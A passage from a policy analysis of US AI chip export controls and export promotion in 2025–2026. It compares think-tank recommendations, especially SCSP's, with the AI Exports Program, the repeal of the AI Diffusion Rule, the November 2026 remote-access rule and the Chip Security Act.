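There was much more agreement about promotion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* (2025) argued that export controls had given the United States time, which it should use to sell American products at every layer of AI before China could make competitive chips in volume. It recommended combining financing, export controls and standards-setting. SCSP's "tech package" was similar but emphasized networks more.

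Egan and SCSP wanted financing from the same two federal lenders, and both wanted to let the International Development Finance Corporation work in richer countries. Egan also thought American companies were putting too much effort into frontier models and too little into useful applications. Better tools for medicine or farming might make other countries less eager to build large computing clusters of their own.

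By December 2025 the think tanks had a programme to comment on, and IFP recognised that its budget was limited. The two lenders had about $305 billion between them for all their projects over the next six years, while America's largest cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. IFP therefore wanted to spend government money in countries such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, where Chinese companies were serious competitors, and leave Europe and the Gulf to the private sector. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) also favoured "swing markets", much as SCSP had favoured "swing states" three years earlier.

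IFP also warned against choosing projects for their size. Microsoft and G42 announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya in May 2024, but by September 2025 they had reportedly not started building, partly because there were too few customers. IFP recommended smaller packages that could grow with demand. SCSP had similarly advised against offering every country the same thing.

The proposals differed more on how to treat allied companies. CNAS would have let selected treaty allies and their companies take part if they offered American companies the same. IFP would have admitted foreign companies only to groups with majority American ownership and leadership, so that American taxpayers did not subsidise foreign competitors. SCSP's 2022 package could combine products from several allies, which puts it closer to CNAS's position.

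IFP preferred that American companies sell cloud services, because the operator could check its customers and cut off anyone who misused the chips, which it could not do after selling the chips outright. One objection is that foreign governments do not want to depend on a company that Washington can pressure. IFP's answer was to put the data centre in the customer's country and use confidential computing, which hides data even from the cloud provider while the chips process it. This only partly answers the objection, because it protects privacy but still lets the American operator turn off the service, a power IFP counted as an advantage.

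FDD's *American AI Exports Program* (2025) welcomed the programme as a chance to extend America's lead over China. ITIF's *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025) was warier. It pointed out that companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were already making large deals abroad, and it did not want Commerce to become their gatekeeper. ITIF also advised selling the programme on its economic and security benefits rather than values. IFP thought talk of American "dominance" would put buyers off. OpenAI, by contrast, had built its proposal around "democratic AI". SCSP's 2022 advice to talk less about democracy in swing states is closer to ITIF's.

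CNAS added that loosening controls on China could undermine export promotion elsewhere. China was keeping its scarce AI chips for domestic use. If it could buy Nvidia's H200 in large numbers, it would have more of its own chips to export, and American companies would face the competitor that Egan had said did not yet exist.

### An order for 20,000 chips

Suppose a data-centre company based in a Tier 2 country wants to buy 20,000 advanced chips. The order is far too large for the AI Diffusion Rule's licence-free allowance, so the company would have needed a licence. BIS would have presumed approval as long as the country had enough room under its cap of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP). That depends on the chip:

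| Chip | TPP of 20,000 chips | Share of the country cap |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 316.8 million | 40% |
| B200 | 720 million | 91% |
| GB200 version | 800 million | 101% |

An order for H100s would have fitted within the cap if other buyers had used no more than 60 per cent of it. The same number of GB200 chips would have exceeded the cap even if nobody else in the country had bought any, unless the government had signed an agreement to raise it.

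The company could instead have applied to become a national validated end user, with its own allowance of 633 million TPP in early 2025. That would have covered 20,000 H100s, but not 20,000 of either newer chip until the allowance rose. It could also have rented from an approved American cloud company. To put 20,000 chips in one Tier 2 country within the 7 per cent limit, the cloud company would have needed the computing power of about 286,000 such chips worldwide (20,000 ÷ 0.07).

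Anthropic's amendments would have changed little for this buyer. The order was already too big for the licence-free allowance, so lowering the allowance would have made no difference, and the site would have been well below the 50,000-chip threshold for a compulsory agreement. The amendments would have mattered mainly if the country had reached its cap, because its government could then have negotiated for more chips.

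OpenAI's proposal would have no country cap, and the choice of chip would not matter. If the country had committed to democratic AI principles and had a good record on diversion, it would be in Tier 1 and the company could buy all 20,000 after meeting the security requirements. If the country had a poor record, the company could still qualify by adding stronger corporate controls and hardware protections against diversion.

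Under SCSP's advice, the company would need a licence, and would get one if its country were "trustworthy" and the order fell within limits that officials updated regularly. SCSP gave no way to tell whether either condition was met. It did not say whether 20,000 chips was a large order, whether to count chips or computing power, or whether a government agreement could raise the limit. For less secure countries, its memo on allies proposed applications and shared data centres. Those might satisfy a hospital system or a power company, but this buyer wants to own the chips, and it is unclear from SCSP's text whether it could.

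## What replaced the rule, measured against SCSP's advice

The Trump administration first dealt with very large chip orders by negotiating with individual governments. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the AI Diffusion Rule in the same week that President Trump toured the Gulf. During the trip, Nvidia agreed to supply an initial 18,000 GB300 chips to Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced that G42 would build a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The White House said the United Arab Emirates had promised to finance American data centres at least as large as its own, and to bring its security rules closer to America's to prevent diversion.

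Carnegie had described this use of chips as leverage and warned that Washington had too few officials to negotiate with each country separately. CNAS (2025) saw the Gulf deals as an early sign that the administration would promote American AI abroad, whereas its predecessor had mainly restricted it.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 made promoting American AI exports official policy. According to CM Trade Law's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House wanted to sell the whole range of American AI technology to countries willing to join an American-led alliance. The plan also called for stricter controls, though it did not settle which chip orders needed a licence. As Bajraktari summarised it, the White House proposed more end-use monitoring in high-risk countries and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wanted allies to adopt matching controls and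 was prepared to use secondary tariffs to discourage other countries from selling what American companies could not.

### How the exports programme works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 alongside the plan. It was one of three orders that put parts of the plan into effect, according to *Trump's Plan for AI* from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The order created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose full-stack export packages and the government helps sell them.

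Only industry-led consortia may propose a package. Each package must include computing hardware with storage, cloud services and networking; systems for preparing data; AI models; security measures; and applications for particular uses such as healthcare or farming. The consortium must also name its target countries and say who will build, own and operate the data centres. Commerce chooses which proposals to back and then markets them, aiming to offer foreign customers what the law firm Davis Polk (2025) calls "turnkey" solutions.

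Mondaq's *US Asks for Input to Shape Global AI Strategy* lists the available support: loans and loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance, technical assistance and feasibility studies. The Economic Diplomacy Action Group, which the Secretary of State chairs, oversees how agencies provide it.

The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration announced the programme on 21 October 2025, according to Mintz's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations*, and then asked for comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, filed its *AI Exports Program Comments* (2025) on 11 December, shortly before the comment period closed. The Commerce Department launched the programme in March 2026.

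The executive order's security conditions are fairly light. A package must include measures to protect its models and systems, and the consortium must obey existing rules on exports, outbound investment and end users. The order does not require the site records and inspections that IFP wanted. Selection for the programme does not replace a chip licence, so a consortium could win Commerce's backing and still have to wait for BIS to approve the hardware.

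### Two changes and a withdrawn draft

BIS changed its licensing policy several times in 2026, and not always in the same direction. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls on China itself. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips, but it would now consider applications case by case if the exports met certain conditions.

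The next attempt was the general licensing rule that BIS sent to the White House in February and withdrew in March. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) quotes its stated purpose as a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad. Citing Reuters, 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that the draft sorted orders by how much computing power the buyer planned to install, with orders of up to 1,000 GB300 chips in the lowest band. The draft would also have required investments from foreign companies, much as the Emirati agreement had.

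That lowest band was fairly generous. A GB300 is at least as powerful as a GB200 (40,000 TPP), so 1,000 of them total at least 40 million TPP, compared with the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order allowance of 26.9 million.

An American official told Reuters that the proposal had never got beyond an early draft. This is hard to reconcile with BIS having submitted it as a final rule, unless the reported terms came from a different text.

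Companies were unsure whether a Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary needed a licence to buy chips. The AI Diffusion Rule had reinforced BIS's earlier position that it did, but BIS had stopped enforcing the rule. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the requirement applied wherever the subsidiary was located, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Trump officials disputed whether there had ever been a loophole.

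### The rule of November 2026

BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after announcing the repeal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the repeal removed several licence exceptions and the export classification for model weights. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of American controls over advanced chips made abroad. The repeal took effect immediately, with public comments open until 19 January 2027.

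In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote its rule. It said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

Until then, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent one. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule restricts rentals by controlling the hardware. A company needs a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China.

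In H100s, that threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760

It would take 760 H100s, running continuously at full 16-bit speed, more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training at which the AI Diffusion Rule began to control a model's weights. The 760-chip threshold is therefore low enough to prevent anyone from renting a frontier training cluster at a single site without a licence. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. That would be a poor way to train one large model but could be enough to run finished models for customers.

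The control also covers later changes of use, so a data centre that buys chips for local customers cannot then freely use them to serve Chinese customers. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers contestable some of the rule's assertions about whether earlier arrangements were legal.

BIS also imposed licence requirements on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had judged these countries to pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report the sale. The rule also restored the older licence requirements for groups of countries that include China,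 the Gulf states and Jordan.

The rules for the data-centre company that wanted 20,000 chips now depend heavily on its location. In Poland or India it would no longer face a country cap, and it could normally buy the chips without a licence as long as it kept Chinese customers below the threshold. With H100s, that means renting less than 4 per cent of its capacity to them. In Malaysia it would need a licence even if it had no Chinese customers.

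### The Chip Security Act

The November rule deals with who uses a chip, but a seller also needs to know where the chip is. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips sent to any foreign country. IFP had wanted location checks only for high-risk destinations.

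Commerce could choose among several mechanisms, including signals from the chip and periodic audits of the site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence before they arrive. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal expertise, but the objection is good. The bill permits unannounced visits but doesn't require them, so the effectiveness of audits would depend largely on how Commerce wrote the rules.

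The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, but Foster's account fits IFP's report that the company had already built location verification into its Blackwell chips.

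In mid-November 2026 senators were considering adding three chip security bills, including this one, to the annual defence bill. Negotiators expected to release the final text in December.

### SCSP's recommendations, one at a time

In the table below, "adopted" means that the government put a measure into effect. A proposal in the Action Plan is not enough.

| SCSP's recommendation | Outcome | Evidence |
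|---|---|---|
| Worldwide licensing of advanced chips | Partly adopted | Licences for selected countries, and a worldwide control on data centres with large Chinese customers |
| Regular updates to chip limits | Not adopted | BIS made changes through separate rules and repealed the country caps |
| Tougher controls on technology reaching China | Partly adopted | Tighter limits on remote access, looser policy on H200 sales |
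| Export controls designed with close allies | Not adopted | The Action Plan proposed matching controls, but BIS issued the November rule as an American regulation |
| Technology sharing based on each ally's abilities and security | Not adopted | The exports programme selects commercial packages and does not rank allies |
| "AGI for Peace" | Not adopted | The exports order asks for no non-proliferation commitments |
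| Applications without model weights for less secure partners | Not adopted | BIS removed the separate control on weights |
| A technology package with federal financing | Adopted | The American AI Exports Program |
| A government centre to put export deals together | Partly adopted | Commerce selects and markets packages that companies assemble |
| Federal help to build data centres in America | Partly adopted | A July 2025 order speeds up permits |

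The licensing result is the most debatable. SCSP asked for a global regime, and BIS repealed the only one it had written. But the November rule pursues SCSP's two aims of denying adversaries large clusters and supplying trustworthy countries. For ordinary buyers, it is narrower than SCSP's proposal, and for some of them it is stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule was. For example, a small order from Brazil would have needed no licence under the old rule's allowance but may need one now.

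Policy towards China is harder to reconcile with SCSP's advice. A Chinese company might now get approval to import H200s, while a data centre in Thailand needs a licence to give the same company large-scale access to them. The November threshold counts total computing power, so it covers access to older chips as well as the newest, though there may be a case for selling China somewhat older chips and only keeping it from renting the newest.

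One part of the November rule resembles SCSP's 2022 proposal to make companies prove that a risky transaction is safe. Chip factories already had to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled data-centre chips unless they could show otherwise. BIS narrowed the ways they can do so when the chip's designer is not on an approved list. SCSP's proposal, however, was for dealings with organisations tied to the Chinese military.

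Commentators disagreed about the Action Plan's approach to alliances. Mintz described a multilateral strategy based on a coalition of allies, and Defense One (2025) noted with some surprise that the plan called for a diplomatic strategy for "an AI global alliance". Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argued that the White House saw the rest of the world as a market that either America or China would supply. The Atlantic Council likewise found "all sticks, few carrots" for international partners. The exports programme that followed supports the critics, because it gives allies something to buy, whereas SCSP had wanted to pool research, electricity and expertise with the most capable of them.

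The Emirati agreement partly follows the logic of "AGI for Peace", since the Emirates got access to American technology in return for promises about security. But SCSP had in mind safeguarded models and applications for countries with weaker security, whereas the Emirates got a plan for one of the world's largest data-centre campuses.

### Agreement and influence

In a July 2025 press release, SCSP (2025) said the plan's main pillars "align broadly" with its vision. Bajraktari went slightly further in the newsletter that month, writing that the export order "directly advances" SCSP's call to make American AI the world's preferred platform. Both statements fairly describe agreement on promoting American AI, but neither amounts to a claim that the White House got the idea from SCSP.

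It could have come from many other sources. The White House received more than 10,000 responses to its request for comments on the plan, and CSET found that the plan incorporated many of the recommendations in those responses. American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* shows that OpenAI and Anthropic also submitted advice on chip exports, while Google and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for more resources for BIS.

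The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) has a much stronger claim than SCSP on location verification. Its researchers wrote what they describe as the first full report on the idea in 2024. They also acknowledged that the plan called only for "exploration" of it.

SCSP's strongest claim to influence is on the technology package, because it published a detailed version in 2022, well before most of the companies and think tanks that urged something similar in 2025. This does not show that officials used its work, because anyone worried about China's Digital Silk Road could have thought of an American equivalent, as SCSP did.

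Better evidence of SCSP's influence would be a distinctive SCSP idea that later appeared in government policy. The obvious candidates are packages that mix several allies' products, a bank owned by allied governments, and "AGI for Peace", but Executive Order 14320 contains none of them. SCSP's staff may have persuaded officials in private, but many others were also recommending most of the SCSP proposals that the government adopted.
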